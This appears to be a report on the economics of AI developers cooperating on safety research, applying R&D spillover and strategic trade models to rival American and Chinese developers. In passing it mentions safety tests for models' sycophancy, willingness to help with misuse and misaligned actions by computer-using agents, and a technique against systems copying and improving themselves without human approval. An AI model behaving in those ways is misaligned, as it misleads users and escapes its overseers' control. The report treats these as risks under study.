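# International cooperation on AI safety research and its effects on rival developers

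## The question and the concepts it needs

AI safety research is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour before its release or training it to stay within the limits its users set. The companies that build AI systems, usually called developers, do a good deal of this work themselves, and some now do part of it together while still competing for customers. Economic theory about joint research between competitors, much of it from the 1980s and 1990s, mostly concerns research that makes production cheaper. Applying this theory to AI takes some care, because a failure of an AI system can hurt people who never bought it, in countries where its developer does no business.

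In early summer 2025 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results, including on the models' tendency to flatter users and their willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI (2025) published its results the same day. A year later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The three companies hope to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

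Suppose two American developers pool their safety research and a developer in China takes no part. That rival may not be far behind. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that the best open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines, trail the leading closed American models by just over four months. Many of those open-weight models come from China, and they are cheaper to run.

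The American developers gain from cooperating if it gives them products that customers trust more, and the Chinese developer may then lose sales. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their 2025 findings online, so the Chinese developer can read them for free and fix the same faults in its own models. The American developers would then lose part of their advantage, but the fixes might also prevent an accident that would have hurt Americans.

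### Two forms of cooperation, two kinds of membership

Research cooperation can mean that firms jointly set each firm's research budget to maximize their combined profit. It can also mean that they share results while each firm sets its own budget. Firms can also do both, setting budgets jointly and sharing results. The 2025 exercise was a case of sharing results.

The difference matters because sharing alone invites free-riding. A firm whose discoveries go straight to its competitor gains less from paying for them, and it can wait for the competitor's discoveries instead. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) models this for research that lowers production costs. Firms in the model that share results but set their own budgets end up with less technological improvement and higher prices than firms that do not cooperate. When firms share results and also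 set budgets together, the combined gain of consumers and producers is usually the highest of all the arrangements compared. So knowing that developers are "cooperating on safety" is not enough for a government to predict whether they will do more research or less.

Writers on international relations use "cooperation" more loosely. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, count even a joint statement of goals that each government then pursues on its own. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed such a statement in Seoul. A statement like that doesn't change budgets or share results, and the economic models are of little use for analysing it.

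Who takes part in the cooperation is a separate question from what form it takes. If only domestic developers take part (companies based in the country whose welfare is being assessed), what they learn can give them an advantage over a foreign rival and shift some of the rival's profit to them. Economists call this rent shifting, and strategic trade theory covers governments' attempts to achieve it through subsidies. If the foreign rival also takes part, the domestic developers lose that advantage, but the rival helps pay for the research and its own systems become safer.

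In practice, some of what members learn reaches outsiders. A spillover is the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches another firm without payment, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Leakage abroad is a spillover from domestic developers to a foreign rival. In the model in *Information sharing and the stability of cooperation in research joint ventures*, outsiders learn more when partners share more with each other. Partners who want to keep information from a rival may therefore have to share less with each other.

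### What safety research does for the firm that pays for it

Safety research can enter a firm's accounts in three ways, and a single project may do so in all of them at once.

Safety work may benefit the firm that does it, by lowering its costs or raising demand for its product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual reasons: buyers pay more for products they know to be safe, and unsafe products bring lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation. For example, when OpenAI tested models that operate a computer on the user's behalf, it found misaligned outcomes in 18.8% of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% with the later GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware. A business that believes these figures has an obvious reason to pay more for the safer model. But Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can judge the safety of complex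 AI systems for themselves, which weakens the firm's incentive to invest in safety. Tests by a competitor could help buyers judge, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* presented the 2025 exercise to business readers partly as an aid to choosing a model.

Research may also lower a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that harms every developer and country, whoever causes it. Askell and colleagues explain the incentive problem with a 2018 recall of some 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as drivers, but the company has too little incentive to protect pedestrians because they are not its customers. Bucknall and colleagues give the AI example of a technique that reliably makes a system less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval. The developer that invents the technique cannot charge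 everyone it protects, and the technique does not make a system built abroad safer until the foreign developer adopts it. Leakage of this kind of research abroad can therefore benefit the home country. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could share such techniques if doing so reveals no sensitive commercial or security information.

Lastly, the research may raise capability, meaning what the system can do. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improved performance. They distinguish the worry that joint research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere from the worry that it might help a rival catch up with the leader. A rival catching up reduces the leader's profit in an ordinary market.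 In a race, where the first to arrive wins a large prize and speed reduces safety, it may also change how much risk each side takes.

Policy tends to combine these roles. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, a bill by the US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would relax antitrust law so that AI companies could tell each other about certain threats. These include loss of control over AI systems, biological threats and cyber threats, which are all shared hazards. They also include attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, which looks more like protection of a commercial and strategic lead.

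### Domestic welfare

In this report, a country gains if its domestic welfare rises. Domestic welfare is home profits net of subsidies, plus home consumers' gains where they buy the product, minus the home country's expected losses from accidents. Subsidies are subtracted because taxpayers fund them. An expected loss is the damage an accident would do multiplied by its probability. Foreign profits and foreign consumers do not count. This rule is harsh, but it is roughly the one a government applies when it asks what its own country gets out of a policy.

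Leaving home consumers out of a welfare analysis can reverse its conclusion. Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* discusses the old suspicion that firms that work closely on research will also start to coordinate prices. The higher prices raise domestic welfare if the firms sell only abroad, because foreigners pay them, but lower it if the firms sell at home, because home consumers lose more than the firms gain. If welfare also includes accident losses, the home country has a stake in how careful the foreign rival is.

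### A small example

How much a foreign rival gains or loses also depends on how firms compete. In quantity competition (Cournot competition), each firm decides how much to supply, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. Suppose one domestic firm and one foreign rival sell the same product. The price is 10 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 7 to make. Each firm then supplies 1 unit, the price is 8, and each earns a profit of 1. Neither can earn more by changing its quantity, because when the rival supplies 1, a firm that supplies *q* earns (2 − *q*) × *q*, which is highest at *q* = 1.

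If one firm supplied 1.4 instead, the other's best reply would be to cut back to 0.8, because the extra supply lowers the price of every unit. Choices are strategic substitutes when a firm's best reply to its rival doing more is to do less.

Now let research cut the domestic firm's unit cost by 0.6, and let a share β of that saving, the spillover, reach the rival. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, give a formula for the quantities, which with these numbers becomes:

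domestic quantity = [3 + (2 − β) × 0.6] / 3

foreign quantity = [3 + (2β − 1) × 0.6] / 3

The table shows the results before research costs are subtracted, and those costs are the same in the last three rows. Consumers' gain is the most buyers would have paid minus what they do pay.

| Case | Domestic quantity | Foreign quantity | Price | Domestic profit | Foreign profit | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
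| No research | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Research, β = 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 1.96 | 0.64 | 2.42 |
| Research, β = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| Research, β = 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.88 |

The domestic firm's research hurts the rival when the spillover is below one half and helps it when the spillover is above one half. The research leads the domestic firm to expand, which lowers the price, but the spillover also reduces the rival's production costs. The threshold is also one half in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's main result, that two firms which set their research budgets jointly do more research than independent firms if the spillover exceeds 0.5. Firms that care about their combined profit spend more on research when it helps the partner and less when it hurts the partner.

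If all the buyers live abroad, complete leakage costs the home country 0.52, because domestic profit falls from 1.96 to 1.44. If all the buyers live at home, lower prices make up for most of that loss, and the sum of domestic profit and consumers' gain falls only from 4.38 to 4.32. If the leaked research also makes the rival's product safer, complete leakage leaves the home country better off when it lowers expected accident losses there by more than 0.52 with buyers abroad, or by more than 0.06 with buyers at home.

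The numbers are invented, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin did not put their two firms in different countries. The example also holds the amount of research fixed. A firm that expects its results to leak may do less research, and this reduction could matter more than any effect shown in the table.

In price (Bertrand) competition, each firm posts a price and buyers go to the cheaper one. If their products are identical and their costs are equal, the two firms undercut each other until the price falls to their cost of 7 and neither makes a profit. If the domestic firm then lowers its cost to 6.4 and nothing leaks, it can charge just under 7, sell 3 units and earn about 1.8, while the rival sells nothing. If everything leaks, both firms charge 6.4 and the domestic firm loses that profit. The home country is still slightly better off with full leakage if all the buyers live there, at 6.48 against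 6.30, because its consumers get the whole cost saving. Real products differ, so price competition is usually milder than this, and a firm usually answers a rival's price cut with a cut of its own. The threshold of one half also depends on the type of competition. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008) found that joint budgeting needs a higher spillover to raise research when firms compete in prices than in quantities.

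It isn't obvious whether AI developers compete mainly on quantity or on price. They commit to computing capacity well in advance, which resembles choosing a quantity, but they also post prices, and many customers can switch between developers.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A model can show that a rival gains if the spillover is above one half, but not how large the spillover between an American and a Chinese developer is. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their own analysis "very partial". In laboratory experiments, volunteers play a simplified race or research game for money, and researchers can see whether people behave as the models assume, though the volunteers risk far less than a company whose survival is at stake. Studies of earlier industries measure how much joint research changed spending, prices or market shares, but mostly for products that posed no worldwide hazard.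 Researchers can also observe what AI developers and governments do now, but can rarely tell what they would have done without the cooperation.

Ideally, we would have direct evidence of how cooperation on AI safety affects countries' welfare. Two surveys of the field did not measure this effect, and they suggest that such evidence was still far off when they were published. In *Economics and AI Risk*, Siegmann (2023) listed which arrangements for sharing safety and capability insights are best as a research question. Two years later, Bucknall and colleagues examined the risks of cooperation between rival countries and left its specific benefits to future work.

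## Models of subsidies to firms that compete abroad

In the textbook theory of trade, where many small firms compete and none earns unusual profits, an export subsidy benefits foreign buyers and the country's taxpayers bear the loss. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) showed that when only a few firms compete and each unit sells for more than it costs to make, a subsidy may also shift profit from foreign firms to the country's own firm. The model does not include research cooperation, but it is the simplest case of this rent shifting, and later models of research rivalry build on it.

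### How an export subsidy can pay for itself

In Brander and Spencer's model, one home firm and one foreign firm make the same product and sell all of it in a third country, so neither government has to consider its own consumers. The home government announces a subsidy for each unit exported. Each firm then chooses its quantity, taking the other's as given. Brander and Spencer make the important assumptions that the government understands the industry and can commit to the subsidy before the firms decide.

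Simple arithmetic illustrates the result in the invented market from the earlier example, and Brander and Spencer prove the general case. The margin on each unit, price minus cost, is 3 minus total quantity. Without a subsidy, each firm supplies 1 unit and earns 1.

Now the home government pays its firm 0.75 per unit. The home firm expands to 1.5 units. That lowers the price, so the foreign firm cuts back to 0.75 units, and the margin is 0.75. The home firm earns the margin plus the subsidy, 1.5 in all, on each of its 1.5 units, for a profit of 2.25. Subtracting the subsidy's 1.125 cost to taxpayers leaves home welfare at 1.125, compared with 1 before. The foreign firm's profit falls to about 0.56.

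The payment itself adds nothing to home welfare, because the firm receives exactly what taxpayers lose. The whole gain comes from the foreign firm cutting its output. If the foreign firm had kept supplying 1 unit, the same subsidy would have lowered home welfare to about 0.86.

Without a subsidy, the home firm could announce that it will supply 1.5 units, but the foreign firm would have no reason to believe it, because if the foreign firm cut back to 0.75, the home firm would earn most by supplying only 1.125. With the subsidy, 1.5 is the home firm's best choice. Brander and Spencer prove that the best subsidy leads the home firm to supply the quantity that a Stackelberg leader would choose, meaning a firm that can fix its quantity first and let its rival adjust.

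When a model also includes home buyers and the subsidy has to cover everything the firm makes, the best subsidy is higher, because firms with market power sell less at home than is efficient.

### Retaliation

The foreign government has the same incentive to subsidize its firm. If both governments set subsidies at the same time, each chooses 0.6 per unit, each firm supplies 1.2 units, and each country ends up with 0.72, compared with 1 when neither subsidizes. Neither gains by stopping alone, since a country that dropped its subsidy while the other kept paying 0.6 would get only 0.64. Buyers in the third country gain 0.88 from lower prices, while the two exporting countries lose a total of 0.56.

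The importing country may also respond, with a countervailing duty, a tariff meant to offset a foreign subsidy. Spencer (1988), in *Capital subsidies countervailing duties*, found that a small enough subsidy for buying additional capital still leaves the subsidising country better off, even after the largest such tariff that world trade rules then allowed.

### Price competition, more firms and entry

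A government can also lose without any retaliation, by subsidising exports when it should have taxed them. *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (Eaton and Grossman, 1986) shows that the best policy depends on the difference between how foreign firms respond to the home firm and how the home firm expects them to respond. In quantity competition, each firm takes its rival's quantity as fixed, although the rival will produce less if the firm produces more. The home firm therefore supplies less than would be best for its country, and a subsidy corrects this. In price competition, each firm takes its rival's price as fixed, although the rival will respond to a price cut by lowering its own price. The home firm therefore charges too little, and a tax generally corrects this. If firms predict each other's responses correctly, the best policy is neither to tax nor to subsidise exports.

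Suppose each firm's sales are 3 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, with prices measured above unit cost. Without a subsidy or tax, each firm charges 2 and earns 4. A home subsidy of 0.3 per unit lowers the home price to 1.84 and the foreign price to 1.96, and home welfare falls to 3.94. A home tax of 0.3 per unit instead raises the home price to 2.16 and the foreign price to 2.04, and home welfare rises to 4.02. The foreign firm gains more from this tax than the home country does, earning 4.16.

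The best subsidy also depends on the number of home firms. In the quantity example, the home country did best when it supplied 1.5 units. Two unsubsidised home firms facing one foreign firm already supply 0.75 units each, or 1.5 together, so the best subsidy is zero. Three home firms supply 1.8 together, so their government should tax exports to stop them driving down the price for one another. This seems to me the most damaging objection for the American case, where several leading developers sell to the same foreign customers.

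If firms can enter a market freely, they keep entering until no unusual profits are left, and a subsidy just attracts more of them. Goldfarb and Trefler (2018) applied this theory to AI in *AI and International Trade*. They thought AI might be an exception, because a firm with more users collects more data, which improves its product and brings in more users. Their main example was the search engine. The argument looks weaker for today's language models if open-weight competitors are as close behind the leaders as Mozilla estimates.

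### Subsidising research instead

Governments that are not allowed to subsidise exports can still subsidise research. *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) models such a subsidy. The government first sets the subsidy, then firms choose how much research to do to lower their unit costs, and finally they choose how much to produce.

Firms in this model over-invest in research even without a subsidy. When research lowers a firm's costs, its rival expects it to supply more and so supplies less. Research therefore raises the firm's profit both by making production cheaper and by reducing the rival's output. The second effect leads each firm to do more research than would minimise its costs.

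Suppose, in the same invented market, that lowering unit cost by *k* costs a firm 8/9 × *k*², and that neither firm's research leaks to the other. Each firm then chooses *k* = 1, supplies 1.33 units and earns 0.89. The total cost of making 1.33 units would be lowest at *k* = 0.75. If the home government subsidises research as much as is worthwhile, the home firm raises *k* to 2.14 and the foreign firm lowers it to 0.43. If both governments subsidise research, both firms choose *k* = 1.36. The table compares the two policies after subtracting subsidies and research costs.

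| Who subsidises | Exports: home welfare | Exports: foreign welfare | Research: home welfare | Research: foreign welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Home government only | 1.125 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 0.16 |
| Both governments | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The research columns are more extreme partly because I assumed a low cost of research, but the pattern is general. Spencer and Brander prove that two countries with identical firms both earn less when both subsidise research than when neither does. Even without subsidies, the firms do more research than would maximise their combined profit, and subsidies increase the excess. The two countries would jointly do best by taxing research so that each firm pays for the harm it does to the other. Consumers in third countries still benefit from lower prices, but in this example their gain of about 0.68 is smaller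 than the exporters' combined loss of 0.85. Spencer and Brander allow that one country might gain from the subsidy contest if the firms are very unequal or if its government moves first.

A government that can also subsidise exports should tax research. A research subsidy makes the home firm a more aggressive seller indirectly, by adding to research that was already wasteful. An export subsidy has the same effect on the rival without the waste, and the government can then use a research tax to bring the firm back to the cheapest mix of research and production. Spencer and Brander therefore predicted that governments would subsidise exports more and research less if trade rules on export subsidies were relaxed.

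They said they were not recommending any of it. They warned that public money may cost the economy more than the amount raised, because taxes themselves do economic damage. In the export example, the gain from the 0.75 subsidy disappears once raising 1 in tax costs the economy more than about 1.11. They expected a government to subsidise when no other government does, and to be willing to negotiate limits once others retaliate.

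### Is a research subsidy the safer choice?

If the right export policy flips between a subsidy and a tax depending on how firms compete, a government may prefer a policy that doesn't. Leahy and Neary (2001), in *Robust rules for industrial policy in open economies*, argue that a subsidy to research or other investment comes fairly close. They consider a government that cannot subsidise exports, and find that the sign of its best research subsidy depends on two effects multiplied together:

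best research subsidy = (effect of foreign research on home profit) × (effect of home research on foreign research)

In Spencer and Brander's model, foreign research hurts the home firm, and more home research leads the foreign firm to do less. Both effects are negative, so their product is positive. Leahy and Neary show that the same holds under price competition with simple linear demand. They also consider investment that makes customers want a firm's goods more, as safety work may do. With this kind of investment, both effects are positive under price competition. Foreign investment lets the foreign firm charge more, which helps the home firm, and home investment encourages foreign investment. The product of the two effects is again positive, so a subsidy is still right.

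Spillovers look as if they should upset this result, but when they are equal in both directions they don't. For quantity competition with identical products, Leahy and Neary's linear model implies that the best subsidy has the same sign as

(2β_in − 1) × (2β_out − 1)

where β_in is the spillover from the foreign firm to the home firm and β_out is the spillover the other way. If the two are equal, this is a square and can't be negative. The earlier threshold of one half now applies in each direction.

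If one spillover is above one half and the other below, the government should tax research. Leahy and Neary's example is a home firm that has much to learn from a technologically advanced foreign firm but little to teach it. The opposite case may be closer to AI. Suppose an American developer publishes its safety results and a foreign rival keeps its own secret, so that β_out is 0.8 and β_in is 0.2. American research then makes further research more profitable for the rival, and the rival's research hurts the American firm. A government that cares only about commercial profit should tax the American research. But Chinese developers also release much of their work, so the real spillovers could be above or below one half.

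The claim to robustness therefore survives a change in how firms compete, whereas the case for export subsidies as a general rule did not. It is less secure when the two firms differ. Leahy and Neary give another such case, where a tax is again best: firms compete on price, the home firm's investment lowers its costs, and the foreign firm's investment raises demand for its product. To choose correctly, a government would have to know what each firm's research does and how much of it leaks to the other. The firms know more about this than officials do, and Goldfarb and Trefler point out that subsidies give firms a reason to capture the process that awards them.

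The gains from a research subsidy may also be modest. Leahy and Neary cite their own simulations, in which the best research subsidy was unlikely to be large or to close much of the gap between free trade and the best outcome a government could reach by also using export policy.

Spillovers also change what happens when every government subsidises. *Multilateral Subsidy Games* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) compares uncoordinated investment subsidies with a ban on them, for a group of similar countries. When little knowledge leaks between firms and their products are close substitutes, governments subsidise too much and a ban would make the group better off, as in Spencer and Brander's model. When a lot of knowledge leaks, each government ignores the benefit its subsidy brings to the other countries, so all of them subsidise too little, and a ban would make the group worse off.

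### Products that gain value as more people use them

The models described so far leave out network effects, which arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) adds them to a model in which one home firm and one foreign firm sell only to buyers in the home country. Each government pays a share of its own firm's research costs, and the home government may also tax or subsidise the foreign firm's sales.

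Hashimzade and Sun find that the foreign government's best subsidy rises when the home government raises its own. As I read their formula, a subsidised home firm loses sales more easily when its rival expands. When it loses sales it also cuts its research, so its costs rise and it loses more sales, which gives the foreign government more reason to help its own firm expand. The result holds without network effects, but they make it stronger. With the research costs they use and moderately similar products, raising the home subsidy from zero to half of research costs raises the best foreign subsidy from about 2.0% to 2.6% without network effects, and from about 4.5% to 7.4% with fairly strong ones.

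Hashimzade and Sun say this fits recent chip subsidies, for which the United States committed $52.7 billion, the European Union aims to raise over €43 billion and China set up a fund of about $47.5 billion. They do fit, but a wish not to depend on foreign suppliers would also explain them. The finding also depends on how the subsidy is measured. In the research example above, where governments pay a fixed amount per unit of cost reduction, the best home subsidy falls from 0.76 to 0.48 when the foreign government subsidises too. A higher percentage doesn't always mean more money, because the foreign firm may be doing less research by then.

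Hashimzade and Sun also find that both countries can gain from a contest in subsidies and import taxes, but only if network effects are strong and the two products are complements or weak substitutes. Buyers of a network product ignore the value that their purchase adds for other users, so they buy too little of it, and subsidies help to correct this. In the numerical examples with moderately close substitutes, when policies included the import tax, the home country gained and the foreign country lost at every strength of network effect. Hashimzade and Sun chose the numbers to illustrate possible patterns and did not fit them to any industry. Rival AI models that do much the same job look like fairly close substitutes, so I expect AI to be nearer to the case where the foreign country loses.

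### Which assumptions fit AI

A few large developers do much of the leading work in AI, and governments can announce support before developers decide what to build. Both facts fit the models' assumptions, although Leahy and Neary caution that a government that cannot commit to its subsidies may do worse than under free trade. Goldfarb and Trefler judged that AI met all the conditions that an earlier study had linked to trade wars, so retaliation is a serious prospect.

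Other assumptions of the basic models fit AI badly. The United States has several leading developers with millions of customers at home, whereas the models assume one firm per country that sells only abroad. Knowledge also spreads through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Goldfarb and Trefler consider the extreme case in which everything Canadian scientists discover moves freely to the United States and China. A Canadian subsidy would then help the world without giving Canada any particular advantage.

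Dixit and Grossman, in *Targeted Export Promotion with Several Oligopolistic Industries*, asked whether helping one exporting industry still benefits a country when several such industries draw on the same scarce resource. Top AI researchers are such a resource, and Goldfarb and Trefler reported in 2018 that they were often paid millions of dollars. If a subsidy to one developer mostly draws researchers away from other domestic firms that also compete abroad, those firms will compete less well against their own foreign rivals.

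None of these models includes accidents, and for AI, including them could reverse the result. In the research example, the home country gained about 0.25 because the foreign firm cut its research by more than half. That cut hurt only the foreign country if the research just made production cheaper, but if some of the research kept AI systems from causing harm, the subsidy also reduced the foreign firm's safety work. The subsidy would then leave the home country worse off if its expected losses from accidents, after allowing for any extra safety at its own firm, rose by more than this gain.

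## Models of research cooperation among domestic firms

Subsidies cost taxpayers money and encourage foreign governments to respond with their own. A government can instead let its firms do research together and pay for it themselves. Whether they then do more research, and whether a foreign rival suffers, depends mostly on how much each firm's research helps the others. Models of this cooperation, like the subsidy models, leave out accidents.

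### Two firms without a foreign rival

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model of two firms in a closed economy, setting research budgets jointly raises research only if the spillover β exceeds one half, because one firm's research helps the other only above that level. A unit of research lowers a firm's own unit cost by 1 and its competitor's by β. The competitor's sales rise by 2β/3 because its own cost falls, but drop by 1/3 because the first firm expands.

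The table applies their formulas to the invented market used earlier, in which the price is 10 minus total sales and each unit costs 7 to make. The spillover is 0.8, and *x* units of research cost a firm 2*x*². Profits are net of research costs.

| Arrangement | Research per firm | Price | Combined profit | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0.23 | 7.73 | 2.38 | 2.58 |
| Joint research budgets | 0.37 | 7.56 | 2.44 | 2.97 |
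| Joint research budgets and joint sales | 0.42 | 8.12 | 2.82 | 1.77 |

With a spillover of 0.2 instead, joint budgeting lowers research from 0.34 to 0.22 and raises the price from 7.73 to 7.83. In every arrangement, firms do less research than would be best for firms and consumers together.

### Adding a foreign rival

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model can be extended to include a foreign firm that sells in the same market. The results below for this extension use the standard formula for quantity competition and do not come from a published paper.

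Suppose only the two home firms do research. One unit of it lowers the firm's own cost by 1, its domestic partner's by *b* (the domestic spillover) and the foreign firm's by *e* (leakage abroad). With three firms, each firm's sales rise by three quarters of any fall in its own cost and drop by one quarter of any fall in a competitor's. One unit of research by one home firm therefore changes sales as follows:

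its own sales: (3 − *b* − *e*) / 4

its partner's sales: (3*b* − 1 − *e*) / 4

the foreign firm's sales: (3*e* − 1 − *b*) / 4

A firm's research raises its partner's sales only if *b* exceeds (1 + *e*)/3, and raises the foreign firm's sales only if *e* exceeds (1 + *b*)/3. Profits before research costs rise and fall with sales, so joint budgeting raises research only if *b* exceeds (1 + *e*)/3.

If nothing leaks abroad, this threshold is one third, which is lower than in the closed economy because the foreign firm now bears part of the loss of sales. If everything leaks, the threshold is two thirds because the foreign firm can also produce more cheaply and takes sales from the partner.

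The next table shows what happens when the home firms move from separate to joint budgets. The price now equals unit cost plus 4, minus total sales, so each firm would earn 1 if nobody did any research. Research again costs 2*x*².

| Domestic spillover *b* | Leakage abroad *e* | Research per home firm | Profit per home firm | Foreign profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 1.21 → 1.22 | 0.54 → 0.61 |
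| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.31 → 0.59 | 1.37 → 1.47 | 0.66 → 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 1.13 → 1.14 | 1.12 → 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.31 → 0.22 | 1.07 → 1.09 | 1.06 → 1.04 |

In the first row, the foreign rival gains 0.07 from cooperation among the home firms, while each home firm gains only 0.01. When little research spills over to other firms, a home firm's research mostly takes sales from its competitors, both home and foreign. The home firms therefore agree to do less research so that they take fewer sales from each other, and the foreign firm loses fewer sales too. If this were safety research that customers value, cooperation would lead the home developers to do 17% less of it.

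When *b* and *e* are equal, both thresholds are one half, and joint budgeting always helps the foreign firm. Below one half, the home firms cut back on research that was hurting the foreign firm, and above one half they do more research that helps it. The foreign firm loses in the second row because the home firms learn much more from each other than it learns from them. In the fourth row, it loses because the home firms cut back on research that was helping it.

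The size of the two spillovers depends partly on the type of research. In a 1990 correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggested that generic, early-stage research spills over more than applied development, and that members of an agreement learn more than outsiders. A general method for testing whether a model is deceptive seems closer to generic research, which suggests that both *b* and *e* are high. A rival also needs some skill to use what it reads. Neary (2000), in *R&D in Developing Countries*, describes models in which a firm must do its own research to benefit from other firms' research. A foreign developer a few months behind would then gain more from a published safety method than one several years behind.

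### Sharing results

Joint budgeting changes how much research the firms do, while sharing results lets each firm use what the others have already found. Holding research fixed in the three-firm market isolates the effect of sharing. If each home firm's research lowers its own cost by 0.2, pooling results that do not overlap lowers each home firm's cost by 0.4.

| Case | Profit per home firm | Foreign profit |
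|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| Domestic pooling | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Domestic pooling, and everything reaches the foreign firm | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In this three-firm model, the home firms earn exactly what they earned before pooling if leakage is complete, whatever the size of the cost saving. The foreign firm gains from pooling if more than a third of the pooled results reach it. With complete pooling and complete leakage, the home country gains nothing if all the buyers live abroad. If they all live at home, lower prices make the home country better off by 0.64, compared with about 0.78 when nothing leaks.

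These figures assume that pooling caused the leak. If the rival would have learned the same share of the home firms' results without pooling, then pooling hurts the rival however large that share is, because it changes only the home firms' costs. So a government should ask how much more a rival learns because domestic developers cooperate. Outsiders as well as Anthropic and OpenAI learned from the published 2025 tests, but each company probably learned more about its own models than a foreign developer could use.

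Kamien and colleagues found that firms that share results but set separate research budgets do less research than firms that do not cooperate. In *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, Kamien and Zang (1993) add that firms earn the most when all of them share results and set budgets jointly. But that result applies to an industry in which every firm takes part, and a foreign rival outside the agreement may change its own research in response.

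### When foreign firms also do research

*International Trade Policy and the National Cooperative Research Act* (DeCourcy, 2001) models two home firms and two foreign firms that all do research and sell in a third country. Spillover is the same between any two firms, at home or abroad, unless the home firms share results. In that case, the spillover between them becomes complete, but spillover to the foreign firms does not increase. The table compares each form of home-firm cooperation with no cooperation.

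| What the home firms do | Home research | Home profits | Foreign profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set budgets jointly | Lower if the spillover is 0.5 or less, otherwise higher | Higher | Higher |
| Share results | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Do both | Higher | Highest | Lower, unless the spillover exceeds 0.77 |

The first row agrees with the three-firm model when *b* and *e* are equal. Sharing results raises the domestic spillover above leakage abroad, which lets the home firms gain at the foreign firms' expense.

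DeCourcy also finds that sharing results and setting budgets jointly benefits the home country more than the best research subsidy does. In a later article, *Cooperative R&D and strategic trade policy* (2005), DeCourcy claims only that cooperation *can* be better than subsidies. The comparison favours cooperation because it assumes that cooperating firms share everything at no cost and that subsidised firms share nothing. A government could both subsidise research and allow sharing.

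The foreign government may respond by letting its own firms cooperate. Unlike the subsidy contest, this can benefit both countries. Motta's *National R&D cooperation* found that if spillovers between cooperating firms are high enough, both countries may be better off when both allow cooperation than when neither does. In Motta's later *Research joint ventures in an international economy*, both governments choose to allow cooperation, and welfare rises in both countries.

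The results change if firms compete on price. DeCourcy finds that cooperation among home firms then benefits every firm, but foreign firms gain more than home firms. A government would therefore rather have the other country's firms cooperate than its own. In Carlson (2008), *Cooperative R&D and Strategic Trade Policy with Bertrand Competition*, only one of two governments ends up allowing cooperation, which is also the best outcome for the two countries together.

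### Partners in different industries

Cooperating firms can also do too much research. *R&D spillovers and the case for industrial policy in an open economy* (Leahy and Neary, 1999) models a country with two exporting industries. Each industry has one home firm and one foreign firm, which sell the same product in a third country. The two home firms never compete with each other, but each receives a share *b* of the benefit from the other's research. At first, the model assumes that none of this benefit reaches foreign firms. The home government can tax or subsidise both exports and research, while the foreign governments do neither.

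Suppose the two industries are identical. If a home firm does slightly more research, its unit cost falls, and its direct saving is that fall times the number of units it sells. If we set this saving to 1, the other home firm saves *b*, so the country saves 1 + *b*. The best research subsidy makes the firm act as if it received the full 1 + *b*.

If research cannot influence what the foreign firm sells, an independent firm counts only its own saving of 1, so it does too little research, and the best subsidy is *b*. Firms that choose their research together count the full 1 + *b* and need no subsidy. Leahy and Neary describe this as a case of the Coase theorem, the idea that those affected by a spillover can deal with it by agreement, without government help.

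But research can also lead the foreign firm to cut its sales, as Spencer and Brander showed. In the linear model, this raises the price by one third of the fall in cost. An independent home firm then counts 1 + 1/3. Cooperating firms count this extra third for both of them, or (1 + 1/3) × (1 + *b*) in total. The best subsidies are:

| | Independent research | Joint research |
|---|---|---|
| Research cannot influence foreign sales | *b* | 0 |
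| Research can influence foreign sales | *b* − 1/3 | −(1 + *b*)/3 |

If *b* is one half, independent firms should receive a subsidy of 1/6, while cooperating firms should pay a tax (a negative subsidy) of 1/2.

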